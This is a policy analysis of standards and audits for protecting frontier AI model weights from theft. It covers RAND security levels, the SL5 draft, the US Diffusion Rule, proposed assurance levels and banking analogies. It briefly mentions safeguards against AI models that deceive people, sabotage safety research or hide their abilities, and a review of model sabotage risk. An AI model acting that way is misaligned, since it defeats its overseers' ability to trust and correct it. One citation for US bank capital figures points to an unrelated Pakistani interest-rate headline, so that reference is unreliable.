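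The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and differed over details of SL3. They disagreed more fundamentally about SL4 and SL5. Some thought that SL3 would stop every attacker, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, but others called that restriction unnecessary or unworkable. They also argued over limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, a measure that Anthropic has since adopted. A tribunal could treat the lower levels as close to professional consensus, but it would have to choose between experts on defences against states.

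The report may also understate the threat. RAND assumes that attackers know of routes that the experts do not, and many national security experts told it that most of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Each level from SL1 to SL4 describes a system that can "likely thwart" a class of attacker, so the definitions also depend on what "likely" means. The feasibility scores concern a single operation, and repeated attempts raise the odds of success. If defences stop 98 per cent of attempts, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 per cent, and two experts could reasonably disagree about whether such a system meets its level.

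### Attempts to specify SL5

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, is trying to turn RAND's highest security level, SL5, into a standard that a company could build to. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), published in March 2026, is the first draft. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore concentrates on what takes longest, such as buildings, hardware and staff vetting.

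The attacker in the draft has the equivalent of 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, and spends several years and up to $1 billion. The minimum attacker in the EU Code has ten people and €1 million. The draft's main use case is a company close to automating its own AI research, because a state would have strong reasons to steal that company's model or to stop a rival from having it.

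Under the draft, a developer would keep its research systems on a network with no outside connections. The weights would sit in separate enclaves on that network, each inside a single facility and running only code that the developer had tested and signed. A physical limit on outgoing data would prevent theft of the weights even if the other defences failed, and larger transfers would have to travel on encrypted drives. According to the draft, this might make it infeasible to train one model across several distant sites. Data sent over any permitted network link between sites must pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a fault in one device does not expose it.

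The design covers development, training and internal use. A developer that sold access to the same model over the internet would need another copy outside the isolated network. RAND warns that thieves can take the weights from a less secure copy, however good the security is elsewhere.

Some of the necessary technology is not commercially available. For example, NVIDIA's Blackwell chips rely partly on a separate processor to protect data in memory, and chipmakers do not design commercial chips to withstand physical attack. Thiergart and colleagues also ask whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help. *AI Security Priorities*, published four months after the draft, still ranks protecting weights from the strongest adversaries among the hardest problems in AI security. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, RAND's lead author, proposes a government-backed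 effort to reach that level.

Outsiders wrote the SL5 draft with help from AI companies. Security engineers from frontier laboratories worked on the technical side, and Thiergart and colleagues thank the security chief of OpenAI and the deputy security chief of Anthropic, among others. This help brought practical knowledge that a ministry would struggle to assemble, but it also gave the regulated companies a say in the content. Under the draft, each company would still decide which of its models need SL5, and its own chief security officer or site security manager would approve the buildings. A legislature that adopted the draft would have to give both decisions to someone independent.

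### The American export rule

In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that controls exports, issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a licence to export advanced chips or the weights of the most advanced models, with easier terms for some countries. Under one exception, set out in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), companies with headquarters in favoured countries could receive weights without a licence if they stored them in a facility that met the security conditions in three paragraphs of the rule. The same conditions applied to data centres seeking a special status for importing chips.

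BIS set those conditions in unusual detail. Paragraph 14 required each facility to meet the security requirements of FedRAMP High, the strictest baseline in the programme that approves cloud services for the US government, plus nine further controls. An accredited outside assessor had to certify compliance every year and make the result available to BIS. The conditions also covered the building, banning windows in the server core and requiring either a roving guard patrol or an intrusion detection system with a 15-minute response time.

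Under paragraph 15, the facility had to store the weights on devices that no other organisation used and limit each interface to the output rate that its legitimate purpose required. If that rate would let someone extract the weights within six months, the interface could offer only narrow functions such as answering users' questions. Continuously copying a two-terabyte model at one megabit per second takes about six months, so for a model of that size the restriction to narrow functions would have covered any faster interface. Under paragraph 18, the facility had to vet staff and run an insider-threat programme.

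The rule's conditions fall between SL3 and SL4 on RAND's scale. RAND lists dedicated devices and an insider-threat programme under SL3, and compliance with FedRAMP High under SL4. The rule did not use RAND's levels, but it did call for facilities to assess their likely attackers.

Because the rule was an export control, it did not apply to a developer that kept its weights on US servers and did not seek the special status. It also exempted deliberate publication, so a company could have posted the same weights online. Domestic storage is the more important case for a host state's diligence, because most leading US developers probably keep their main copies in the US.

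Companies were due to start complying with the rule on 15 May 2025, and with the three security paragraphs on 15 January 2026. On 13 May, the Trump administration argued in BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the requirements would have stifled innovation and burdened companies. Commerce told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, that it had only begun the process of rescinding the rule. GAO found that the announcement was not a final rescission and that the rule remained in the Code of Federal Regulations. According to the law firm Pillsbury, GAO also concluded that the instruction not to enforce the rule was itself a rule subject to the Congressional Review Act, which lets Congress overturn agency rules.

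If weights later leaked from a US company, a claimant could still cite the rule. In January 2025 the US government identified specific precautions for weights and considered a year long enough to adopt them, which makes it harder to argue that they were unknown or impractical. The United States would reply that it wrote the precautions for foreign facilities and has since rejected them as too burdensome. That reply would be stronger if the department had explained which security conditions were excessive, but it objected to the rule as a whole.

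### Standards still in preparation

The US defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, the yearly law on defence policy, calls for a security framework for AI. OSIbeyond's *CMMC Is Getting an AI Upgrade*, a consultancy's guide for defence contractors, connects the framework to the cybersecurity certification scheme that contractors already face. The risks it lists include tampered model weights and the theft of AI systems. Such a framework could have real force with developers that want defence contracts, but it would not cover those that do not sell to the military.

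The Defense Department's existing advice is looser. Its *AI Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* tells those responsible for a system to set their own security objectives as early as possible, because missions vary, and offers tables of priorities to help them. The government wrote this standard, but the people who must follow it still supply much of its content.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls that underlies both FedRAMP and the SL5 draft. It is now preparing "overlays", which adapt selected controls from the catalogue for AI. The overlays cover model weights among other components, and NIST describes them as guidelines. Its 2025 concept paper proposed five use cases, according to Digital Health Insights. The annotated outline that NIST (2026) released in January deals with predictive AI, meaning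 systems that forecast or classify, which are quite different from frontier models. In the outline, NIST assumes that the organisation already meets the catalogue's moderate baseline, and it asked for comments on that assumption. The Diffusion Rule started from the high baseline.

The European standards body ETSI has produced EN 304 223, a set of baseline cybersecurity requirements for AI models and systems in general. European standards are normally voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. A baseline that a small software firm can meet cannot require the isolation or staff vetting that a frontier developer may need. The standard is therefore useful mainly as a minimum, and a frontier developer that did not meet it would have difficulty defending itself.

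| Text | Author | Binding? | In force? | Weights addressed specifically? | Controls or attackers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security levels (2024) | RAND | No | Published | Yes, the main subject | Both: attackers define each level, controls illustrate it |
| SL5 draft (2026) | SL5 Task Force, with industry | No | First draft | Yes, with research software and other assets | Both, for the strongest attackers only |
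| AI Diffusion Rule (2025) | US Commerce Department | Yes, for exports and certain data centres | Codified when GAO reviewed it, but not enforced | Yes | Controls |
| Defence act framework | US Defense Department | Through contracts, if adopted | In preparation | Among other risks | Not settled |
| AI overlays | NIST | No | In preparation | Among other components | Controls |
| EN 304 223 | ETSI | No, unless a law or contract adopts it | Published | Not the main subject | Baseline requirements |

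The only binding text that addresses weights in detail is the one its own government decided not to enforce.

### Controls or attackers

A benchmark has to be clear, allow comparison between developers and let outsiders check compliance. The Diffusion Rule is clear. Its condition of "dedicated devices not used by other organisations" means the same thing in the United States and abroad, and a yearly certificate lets outsiders check it. The rule is less useful for comparison because a facility either meets the conditions or does not, so it would identify a firm that lagged behind but not show how far ahead the best firm was.

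RAND's security levels are the best of these standards for comparing developers, because they provide a common scale that company frameworks lack. Compliance with them is harder to check, because hired testers can only imitate attackers no more skilled than themselves. For SL4, RAND wants testers with experience of dealing with intelligence agencies, which few people outside government have.

In other regulated industries, compliance with a list of controls can fall far short of security. RAND cites the US government's assessment that several foreign agencies can penetrate American critical infrastructure, and infers that the security requirements and resources in those sectors are not always enough to keep foreign states out.

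A security level defined by the attacker it must withstand stays useful longer than one defined by specific technology, because "withstand a criminal syndicate" still makes sense after the current encryption hardware is obsolete. But this requires someone to keep the description of the attacker current. The EU Code and RAND describe the SL3 attacker partly by headcount and budget, and ten people with a capable AI model can do more than ten people could in 2024. Nevo warns that AI models will make attackers with few resources increasingly capable. If nobody revises the measures, a company could keep its SL3 label while its protection against criminals declined.

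A tribunal could combine the two by setting the required level of security according to the attacker and treating the list of controls as provisional evidence of whether the developer met it. RAND similarly suggests that a benchmark can show whether a company consistently falls short of what experts expect or reaches the same goal by other means. A developer that lacked one measure on the SL3 list could explain what it did instead. If it lacked half of them, its host state would have to explain why it had accepted the shortfall.

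### The case against prescription

Detailed rules give companies certainty, but they date quickly and, according to *From Principles to Rules*, encourage box-ticking. The study recommends that regulators begin with broad principles, closely supervise how developers apply them, and move toward rules as knowledge improves. This recommendation assumes, among other things, that many safety practices are still new and that regulators have limited expertise. The study notes that heavier use of rules might be better if these assumptions are wrong.

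Only some weight security practices are new. Encryption, access logs and approval by a second person are decades old, and RAND's experts agreed on most of what SL1 and SL2 should contain. Defences against AI-specific attacks are new, and RAND expects recommendations about them to change quickly. A regulator could therefore prescribe the established measures now and rely on principles and close supervision for the rest. This approach is consistent with *From Principles to Rules*, which says that some requirements could already take the form of rules.

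Scheduled revision partly solves the problem of outdated controls. When NIST revised its catalogue in August 2025, FedRAMP planned to carry the changes into its own baselines without separate public comment. A law that requires compliance with "FedRAMP High" can thus stay current without a vote. The Diffusion Rule's main requirement worked this way, but the rule also cited version 1.0 of a set of goals from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and would have kept citing it after CISA issued a new version. The drawback of automatic updating is that the legislature commits companies to requirements it has not seen. A treaty that did the same would let a US agency rewrite other countries' obligations.

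Critics also fear that published controls will help attackers. If a public rule requires every developer to use a particular device, thieves know which device to study, and a flaw in it could expose every company at once. The help to thieves is limited, because RAND published its lists in full and a category such as "dedicated devices" reveals little about how one company has configured its network. The Diffusion Rule made the yearly certificate available to BIS without requiring its publication. A shared flaw is the more serious danger, and it is a reason to prescribe objectives or qualities and let companies choose different products, as the SL5 draft does with its two encryption suppliers.

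Cost is a stronger objection for small developers, because fixed requirements such as guards take a larger share of their budgets. But a small firm's weights are no less dangerous, and a lighter rule for small firms would make them more attractive targets for thieves. Shared facilities are a better answer. RAND notes that companies gain many protections by using modern cloud providers, and the Diffusion Rule applied its conditions to the facility, so several developers could have rented space in a compliant one if each had its own devices for weights. Renting does not protect weights from the developer's own staff, who may still have access to the file. Companies never had to comply with the rule, so it produced no evidence of what compliance would have cost.

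Nearly all the detailed texts are American, and this is the most relevant objection to using them as an international benchmark. The SL5 draft takes its building rules from standards for US intelligence facilities, and the Diffusion Rule accepted only assessors that the FedRAMP office had recognised. The rule also sorted countries into groups with different privileges, so a government in a less favoured group had reason to see the security conditions as part of a policy directed against it. China has little reason to accept an American standard as the measure of its diligence, and a European state might hesitate too.

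RAND warns that developers will find it much harder to protect weights in countries whose intelligence services target organisations within their own borders. In such a country, even a developer that met SL4 might be unable to keep its weights from the state responsible for supervising it.

Equivalence clauses partly answer the objection about national authorship. The SL3 list specifies a particular NIST publication "or equivalent", and the EU Code accepts a different control if it achieves the same objective. A treaty could likewise specify a type of attacker and accept any national standard that stops it. The SL5 draft shows how some national requirements might be adapted for use in other countries. It replaces government security clearances with a vetting scheme that a private company could run anywhere, subject to local employment and privacy law. But if each state decides which standards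 are equivalent for its own companies, a lenient government can declare a weak standard equivalent to a strong one. To prevent this, states would have to give the decision to a body they all trust and let it see enough of each company's defences to make the comparison.

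## Checking whether a developer met its own standard

Outside standards describe good security, but someone still has to examine each developer. The examiner may be checking compliance, adequacy or effectiveness, and the word "audit" tends to be used for all three without distinction. *Compliance* is whether the developer did what it committed to in its own standard. *Adequacy* is whether that standard is strict enough for how dangerous the model is. *Effectiveness* is whether the defences would stop the attacker the developer has named.

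Suppose a developer commits in its framework to protecting its most capable models from organised criminals by having two employees approve every export of the weights and by reviewing access rights every quarter. An examiner finds 40 exports in the year's records, each with two approvals, and four reviews on schedule, so the developer has complied. But its newest model can find unknown flaws in well-defended software, so a foreign intelligence service would probably want it, and the framework is inadequate because it covers only criminals. The defences may not even stop criminals, because the approval rule governs only the company's export tool. A gang with an administrator's stolen password could copy the decrypted weights from a running server without using that tool or triggering a request for approval.

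A second developer might have excellent defences against intelligence services but hold one quarterly review three weeks late. It would have broken its own rule, so California's Attorney General could fine it but not the first developer.

A host state that has checked only compliance can tell a tribunal that the company met its own standard. To defend its own diligence, the state would also need evidence that the standard was strong enough.

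### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

A complaint made within weeks of SB 53 taking effect suggests that compliance is harder to check than it sounds. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework, and therefore the law, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and OpenAI's first to reach the High level for cybersecurity. The framework requires special safeguards for models with high cyber risk, to guard against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The group said that OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before launch.

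OpenAI denied any breach but conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". In the safety report it published with GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI said the extra safeguards apply only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It judged that the model lacked this ability. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the group Encode, found no ambiguity in the documents.

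Even if everyone accepted OpenAI's reading of the condition, they could still disagree about whether its model met it. OpenAI has acknowledged that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, so it relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI thus wrote the condition, interpreted it and decided whether its model met it.

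A court could borrow the contract-law rule that ambiguous wording is read against the party that wrote it, which would favour the Midas Project. OpenAI's lawyers would answer that a state should not fine a company over words with two reasonable meanings. If courts accepted that argument, vague drafting would also protect developers at the compliance stage.

Outsiders must be able to tell what a benchmark requires without the developer's help. Calvin and the Midas Project each stated what the framework required, and OpenAI rejected their readings. One dispute does not show that every framework is this uncertain, and OpenAI could have fixed the sentence with a few words. The timing is more troubling, because OpenAI gave its explanation as it released the model, when it had the most to gain from the lenient reading. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should at least have clarified the rule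 before the release. A regulator could require all developers to do so, which would prevent them from interpreting their frameworks for the first time while relying on those interpretations.

California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation when Nolan asked in February 2026. The Midas Project was able to complain because it could compare the risk level OpenAI had announced for the model with the company's published framework and safety report. That dispute did not concern weights, but a similar breach of a weight-security rule would probably go unnoticed unless an employee reported it, because outsiders cannot see who has access to a company's weights or which exceptions managers have granted.

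### How much secrecy each question needs

Checking whether a developer met its own standard is difficult because the information that would convince an outsider is often the information an adversary wants. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, call this the transparency-security trade-off, a term they borrow from arms control. A diagram of the network around the weights would help an expert judge whether the defences work, but it would also help a thief plan a way in. Developers therefore have a good reason to publish few details about their security.

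That reason does not apply equally to all three questions. Judging effectiveness requires the most sensitive material, such as server configurations, administrators' names and past test results. Judging compliance requires internal records, which are also sensitive, but an examiner can sample them without publishing them. Judging adequacy requires much less, because an outsider who knows what the model can do and which attackers the developer plans for can form a view of whether the standard is ambitious enough. Anthropic has published this kind of information, including the attackers its standard leaves out, although naming them may show a foreign intelligence service where the defences are weaker. Security is only a weak reason for other developers not to say which attackers they plan for, since a general description such as "criminal groups with up to ten experts" reveals nothing about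 how the network is built.

Checking is harder between states, because the government asking for proof may also run the intelligence service most likely to try to steal the weights. A host state could reasonably refuse to send it the developer's network diagram. Without it, the injured state would have only the public framework and whatever it could infer from events after a leak. *Corfu Channel* helps a little, since the International Court of Justice accepted indirect evidence when the other state controlled most of the proof.

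### Disclosing the result without the details

Developers can disclose security details to a regulator in confidence, as signatories of the EU Code do in their Model Reports. By comparing the attackers that several companies say they defend against, the regulator can judge better than any outsider whether their standards are adequate. But a report is the company's own account, so the regulator must inspect evidence other than the report before confirming compliance.

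An independent auditor can do that inspection and publish only the conclusion. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the board, executives and in some cases regulators receive the full report. The public would get a summary that the auditor had confirmed was fair. For the most sensitive files, auditors could work at the company's offices on monitored devices, and the company could divide the material so that no auditor saw all of it.

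Hired attackers give the most direct evidence of effectiveness. In a penetration test, specialists try to break in, and the company can disclose whether they succeeded without revealing how they tried. A bare "they failed" is weaker evidence than it sounds. If each attempt has a probability *p* of success, the probability that ten independent attempts all fail is

(1 − p)¹⁰

The chance of ten failures in a row stays above 5 per cent until *p*, the success rate per attempt, reaches about 26 per cent. Ten failures are therefore compatible with defences that a similar attacker would beat one time in five. To rule out a success rate above 5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, the company would need 59 failures in a row, and the testers would have to be as good as the real attackers.

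The disclosed result should state at least the testers' budget, how long they had, what access they started with, which systems they could attack and the date. Brundage and colleagues describe several ways in which a true finding about one part of a company can mislead readers about the whole. The public interface may be well defended while the storage for weights is exposed. The company may also have sent a customised copy of its weights to a customer-controlled data centre that nobody tested. Because companies change their systems constantly, a conclusion can be out of date within weeks.

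### A proposal for auditing frontier developers

The January 2026 proposal by Brundage and colleagues is the most developed plan for combining these methods. An auditor would check the company's claims about safety and security, including theft of weights, and compare its practice with its own policies, applicable regulations and the industry's best practices. The comparison with its own policies would show whether the company complied with them. The comparison with best practice would begin to address whether those policies are adequate, although this benchmark falls if the company's rivals relax their security. To assess whether security measures are effective, the proposal recommends making adversarial testing a core part of security audits.

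Brundage and colleagues grade audits by four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which state how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves.

| Level | Length and access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; relies heavily on what the company says | Glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
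| AAL-2, moderate | Months; internal records and staff interviews | Negligence, basic security failures, departures from policy in the areas examined | Problems in areas not sampled; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; any system, process or decision | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
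| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, even on a fairly small scale | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

An assurance level measures how confident an auditor is in its conclusions, not how secure the company is. An auditor could conclude at AAL-3, with high confidence, that a developer's safeguards are very poor. RAND's security levels grade the defences, so a tribunal would want both ratings. It could learn a good deal from a finding of SL2 at AAL-3, whereas a claim of SL4 at AAL-1 would rest largely on the company's word.

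Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. When they wrote, they thought that AAL-1 was achievable immediately and AAL-2 by mid-2026, and that the two higher levels were not yet feasible but might become so during 2027 if significant investment began soon. For due diligence, AAL-2 may be enough in many cases, because it can find negligence, sloppy practice and basic controls that do not work, which a careful supervisor would be expected to catch. It would not reliably catch an employee who carried the weights out on a USB stick, an example the proposal uses to show how hard it is to prove that nothing is missing. However, due diligence does not require a state to guarantee that no such employee exists.

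Outside assessors have little experience with such checks so far. Most assessments test what a model can do and give little attention to how the company is run. One of the first engagements that Brundage and colleagues count as AAL-1 was METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk that a model might sabotage its developer's work, a different risk from theft. Security testing is an older profession with many more practitioners, so an AI auditor could hire security testers, provided it also sees their findings.

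Brundage and colleagues find that, apart from companies' own policies, an auditor has "few substantive standards" to measure against in existing regulation, since the rules generally require a company only to have some kind of policy. They also report that no universally accepted and sufficiently detailed auditing criteria exist for frontier AI. Their comparison of rules credits California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU Code with fully covering information security. All three do address the topic, but only the Code prescribes controls and a minimum attacker that developers must defend against, so the complaint about missing standards applies much more to the American statutes than to the EU Code.

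If the law sets no standard, the auditor has to supply one. Brundage and colleagues would let experts write criteria where existing frameworks give too little guidance, and would let auditors define their own measures of success. This could produce good standards quickly, but it could also let developers choose the auditor with the mildest criteria, a danger they acknowledge. Many of the proposal's 48 authors work for organisations that study or test AI, some of which could gain work if auditing became compulsory. That is a reason to examine the cost estimates and timetables carefully, but it does not weaken the observation that the law lacks standards, which anyone can check by reading the statutes.

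Payment is the other weak point. The proposal bars fees that depend on the result, but an auditor who hopes for next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. In other fields, a client that supplies more than 10 or 15 per cent of an audit firm's fees can raise doubts about the firm's independence. There are so few frontier developers that a specialist firm would find it hard to keep each client below that share. Brundage and colleagues therefore call for payment models that avoid direct dependence on the audited company. They also propose a non-profit body to inspect the auditors and withdraw their accreditation if necessary, under standards that need government approval.

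### California's two auditing laws

On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors. One of them, SB 813, creates the status of "independent verification organization" for auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to decide who qualifies and on what grounds it may suspend them. Those grounds must take account of lapses in the auditor's own cybersecurity. This is sensible, because an auditor that knows several developers' weaknesses would be a valuable target.

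SB 813 defines an audit as an assessment of the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a developer needs to comply with state law. For weights, the main state law is SB 53, so an auditor working under SB 813 would check compliance with that law and would not have to assess anything else. SB 813 does not require any company to hire an auditor, and Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls the arrangement a "voluntary flexible framework" in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. Illinois does require a yearly audit, but that audit also measures compliance.

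Earlier drafts of the bill, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), went further. Under the first version to deal with AI, private bodies would have certified models according to plans for mitigating specific risks, including "model autonomy and exfiltration". Certification would have given a developer a defence against injury claims. A later draft reduced this to a presumption of reasonable care that a claimant could rebut. Another draft defined an audit as a test of whether a model met minimum safety or security requirements under state law, but legislators replaced this with the wording on internal controls. An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes a version that also covered assessments under an "advanced safety standard". Those assessments could have tested whether a developer's security was adequate, if the standard had been demanding.

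The legislature had reason to remove the legal protection, because under the early drafts a private certifier with weak criteria could have shielded a careless developer from its victims' claims. But this also removed the main incentive to volunteer, and the final law offers little in its place. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI model, an audit under a standard identified through SB 813 is relevant evidence but does not decide the case.

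That clause may still give SB 813 some influence over adequacy. The agency must convene working groups, including engineers from competing companies and AI safety experts, to help identify standards. If a group endorsed something like RAND's levels for weights, a court could use an audit against them to see how strong a company's security was. But the law doesn't require the groups to address weights, and engineers from the companies under discussion would help choose the standard.

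The second law, AB 1405, provides for the registration of AI auditors, and CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) lists it as a companion chapter. CIO Dive describes it as a state registry with standards for auditors' independence, transparency and integrity. The law does not directly address any of the three questions, because it regulates the auditors who answer them. Its independence standards could still matter to a tribunal, which would give little weight to a clean audit from a firm that the developer partly owned.

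The software industry group BSA opposed SB 813 as premature. It argued that the bill did not do enough to ensure that state-designated verifiers would be competent and credible, and that California should build on national and international accreditation. The final text partly meets this objection by requiring the agency to consider auditors' expertise and independence and, where practicable, to align its criteria with existing professional standards. The verifiers' competence will depend on criteria that the agency may not publish until the end of 2027.

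Developers also have a legal reason to hesitate before volunteering for an audit. Cooley warns that audit reports could show regulators where a company's practice departs from its policies, and could become evidence in litigation. It advises companies to review the role of legal privilege, which keeps certain communications with lawyers out of court. A company that arranged its audit through its lawyers might try to withhold the findings that a claimant or the host state most needs.

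### An auditor that another state would believe

Compulsory audits would help a host state supervise its developers, but a foreign government might not trust an auditor whom the developer pays and the host state licenses. Brundage and colleagues accept that a very sceptical party would not rely even on AAL-3 when the stakes were very high. They designed AAL-4 for that situation, compare it to arms control, and give cooperation between the United States and China as one possible use. It would require tamper-evident records, inspections at short notice and perhaps auditors from more than one country. Outside assessment is less developed in China, and they leave open how to overcome the political obstacles to introducing it there.

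A less ambitious arrangement places outside auditors permanently inside the company, with at least the access an ordinary employee has. Brundage and colleagues note that US supervisors do this at the most important financial institutions and at nuclear power plants. A resident auditor could see whether staff ask for the second approval before exporting weights, and could notice an exception on the day a manager grants it. These observations would settle most compliance questions and give useful evidence on effectiveness. The auditor could report on adequacy only if the agreement allowed criticism of the standard itself, which a company could refuse while still accepting resident auditors.

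The proposal suggests letting several governments appoint and remove members of the board that oversees auditors. An injured state would then have had some say in who judged the auditors' work, without seeing the developer's network diagram. But the governments would still need to agree on the level of security that auditors should look for.

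## Self-set standards in banking, nuclear security, pollution control and data protection

Companies and governments in other fields have also set their own standards, which outsiders then had to judge. Large banks calculate their own risk, governments decide which thieves a nuclear site must be able to stop, some American factories write their own pollution plans, and American companies that hold personal data largely decide what reasonable security means. Only some of these fields developed a common measure, and the regulated parties never produced it alone.

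### Banks that measured their own risk

A bank must fund part of its business with capital, mostly its shareholders' money, so that it can absorb losses. The amount depends on its risk-weighted assets, a total in which a risky loan counts for more than a safe one. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors, writes the international rules, which bind banks only once countries adopt them. In the 1990s the Committee began to let banks estimate their trading risk with their own models, if their supervisors approved, and in 2004 it extended this to loans. The usual measure of trading risk is value at risk, the loss that a portfolio should exceed only one time in a hundred. A bank whose model showed less risk needed less capital, so it had a reason to prefer a lenient model.

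In its first test, the Basel Committee gave fifteen banks identical hypothetical portfolios to see how much their risk models differed. Its *Report on the regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets for market risk* (2013) described substantial differences even for a portfolio of mostly simple positions. About a quarter of the variation came from multipliers that national supervisors had applied to the banks' results. The banks' published accounts did not give investors enough detail to tell how much of the variation across actual portfolios reflected differences in risk.

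A second test covered 17 banks in nine countries and added complex products. According to the Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013), the implied capital requirement for the largest mixed portfolio ranged from €6.3 million to €19.7 million. One bank would have needed three times as much capital as another to hold the same assets, although supervisors had approved both banks' models. When the Committee recalculated value at risk using the same technical settings for every bank, such as the length of the price history, the spread fell by about a third. The Committee did not try to decide which bank was right. It also wanted to keep some variety, because the financial system could become less stable if all banks used the same model.

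Banks also decided which assets they intended to trade, and that decision determined which capital rules applied. In its *Fundamental review of the trading book*, the Committee called this intent "an inherently subjective criterion that is difficult to police". An AI developer has similar discretion when it judges whether its own model has crossed a threshold that requires stronger security, as OpenAI did when it decided that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy.

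The Committee's main response came in 2017. The Basel Committee's *Finalising Basel III* (2017) introduced an output floor, which limits how much a bank can gain from its own models. If M is the bank's total from its models and S is the total under the standardised method that supervisors wrote, the bank must use

max(M, 0.725 × S)

A bank with a standardised total of €100 billion and a model total of €50 billion must therefore count €72.5 billion. At the 6 per cent minimum for the better kinds of capital, it needs €4.35 billion instead of the €3 billion its model total would require. The floor was to start at 50 per cent in 2022 and reach 72.5 per cent in 2027.

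The 72.5 per cent floor was a compromise, not a figure derived from a theory of risk. Stefan Ingves, then the Committee's chairman, explained that some members had wanted a higher floor and others a lower one (American Banker's *Global regulators agree on capital ‘floor’ for remaining Basel rules*). States may be able to agree on a somewhat arbitrary minimum for weight security in the same way, but they would first need an equivalent of S, meaning a calculation or list of measures that no developer wrote.

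The second test also showed how such a floor can fail. For one group of complex products, the rules already had a supposedly standardised floor, but banks had to put their own estimates of default into it. The floor varied more from bank to bank than any of the models it was meant to limit. The EU Code has a similar weakness. Outsiders wrote its description of the minimum attacker, but the developer makes the first estimate of whether its defences would stop that attacker.

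The Committee stopped letting banks use their own models for operational risk, which covers losses from failed processes, people and systems or from outside events, because such losses are hard to predict. It also restricted these models for loans to large companies and financial institutions, reasoning that assets that rarely default cannot be modelled reliably. Both problems apply to the theft of AI model weights, which is an outside event that exploits a failure of systems or people and almost never appears in records.

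The European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU agency, still gives banks identical portfolios. The EBA's *Results from the 2025 Market Risk Benchmarking Exercise* (2026) covers 43 banks, all those in the EU that use their own models for market risk. It measures the spread between the bank a quarter of the way up the ranking (Q₁) and the bank three quarters of the way up (Q₃):

(Q₃ − Q₁) / (Q₃ + Q₁)

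The average spread for value at risk was 18 per cent in 2020, 27 per cent in 2021 and 14 per cent in 2025. A spread of 14 per cent means the upper bank's figure is about a third higher than the lower bank's. The spread is much wider for the incremental risk charge, which covers the risk that the companies and governments whose debt a bank trades will default or be downgraded. It was 49 per cent in 2020 and 43 per cent in 2025. A spread of 43 per cent means the upper bank's figure is two and a half times the lower bank's.

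Banks' models can therefore converge on simple risks. But they did so while the EBA was sending national supervisors a yearly list of outliers and the supervisors were questioning the banks, so this convergence is poor evidence that companies would converge if left alone. The persistent spread in the second measure is more relevant to weights. The Basel Committee had suspected that the spread arose because the measure concerns extreme losses, but using a less extreme cut-off made little difference. The assumptions that mattered most included how likely each borrower is to default and how much defaults tend to occur together. Experts on weight security would likewise have to estimate each developer's chance of a theft and whether one flaw could expose several developers.

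Countries have also diverged materially in how they have adopted the final Basel rules, according to Grant Thornton's *The Tower of Basel III*. In March 2026, US regulators proposed replacing internal models for credit and operational risk with standardised rules (Hogan Lovells' *Federal banking agencies issue long-awaited Basel III endgame reproposal*). Banks could still use models for market risk, but only with approval and only for trading desks whose models are robust enough (Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution*, 2026). The proposals would lower large banks' capital requirements by about 4.8 per cent, whereas a 2023 plan would have raised them by about 20 per cent (Asharq Al-Awsat's *باكستان ترفع الفائدة 50 نقطة أساس إلى 12 % لاحتواء مخاطر التضخم*). Standards are easier to compare when companies do not write their own, but they are not necessarily stricter.

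### A threat that each state defines for itself

In nuclear security, each state writes its own standard. The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, opened for signature in 1980, originally applied mainly to material in international transport. It sorts material into categories by type and quantity and sets protection measures for each category in transit. Two kilograms of plutonium is enough for the highest category. An amendment adopted in 2005 and in force since May 2016 extended the treaty to material and facilities inside each country.

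The amendment requires an "appropriate" system of protection and lists twelve principles, which states must apply as far as is reasonable and practicable. Under one of them, a state should base its protection on its own current evaluation of the threat, and the treaty does not specify what kind of thief the protection must stop.

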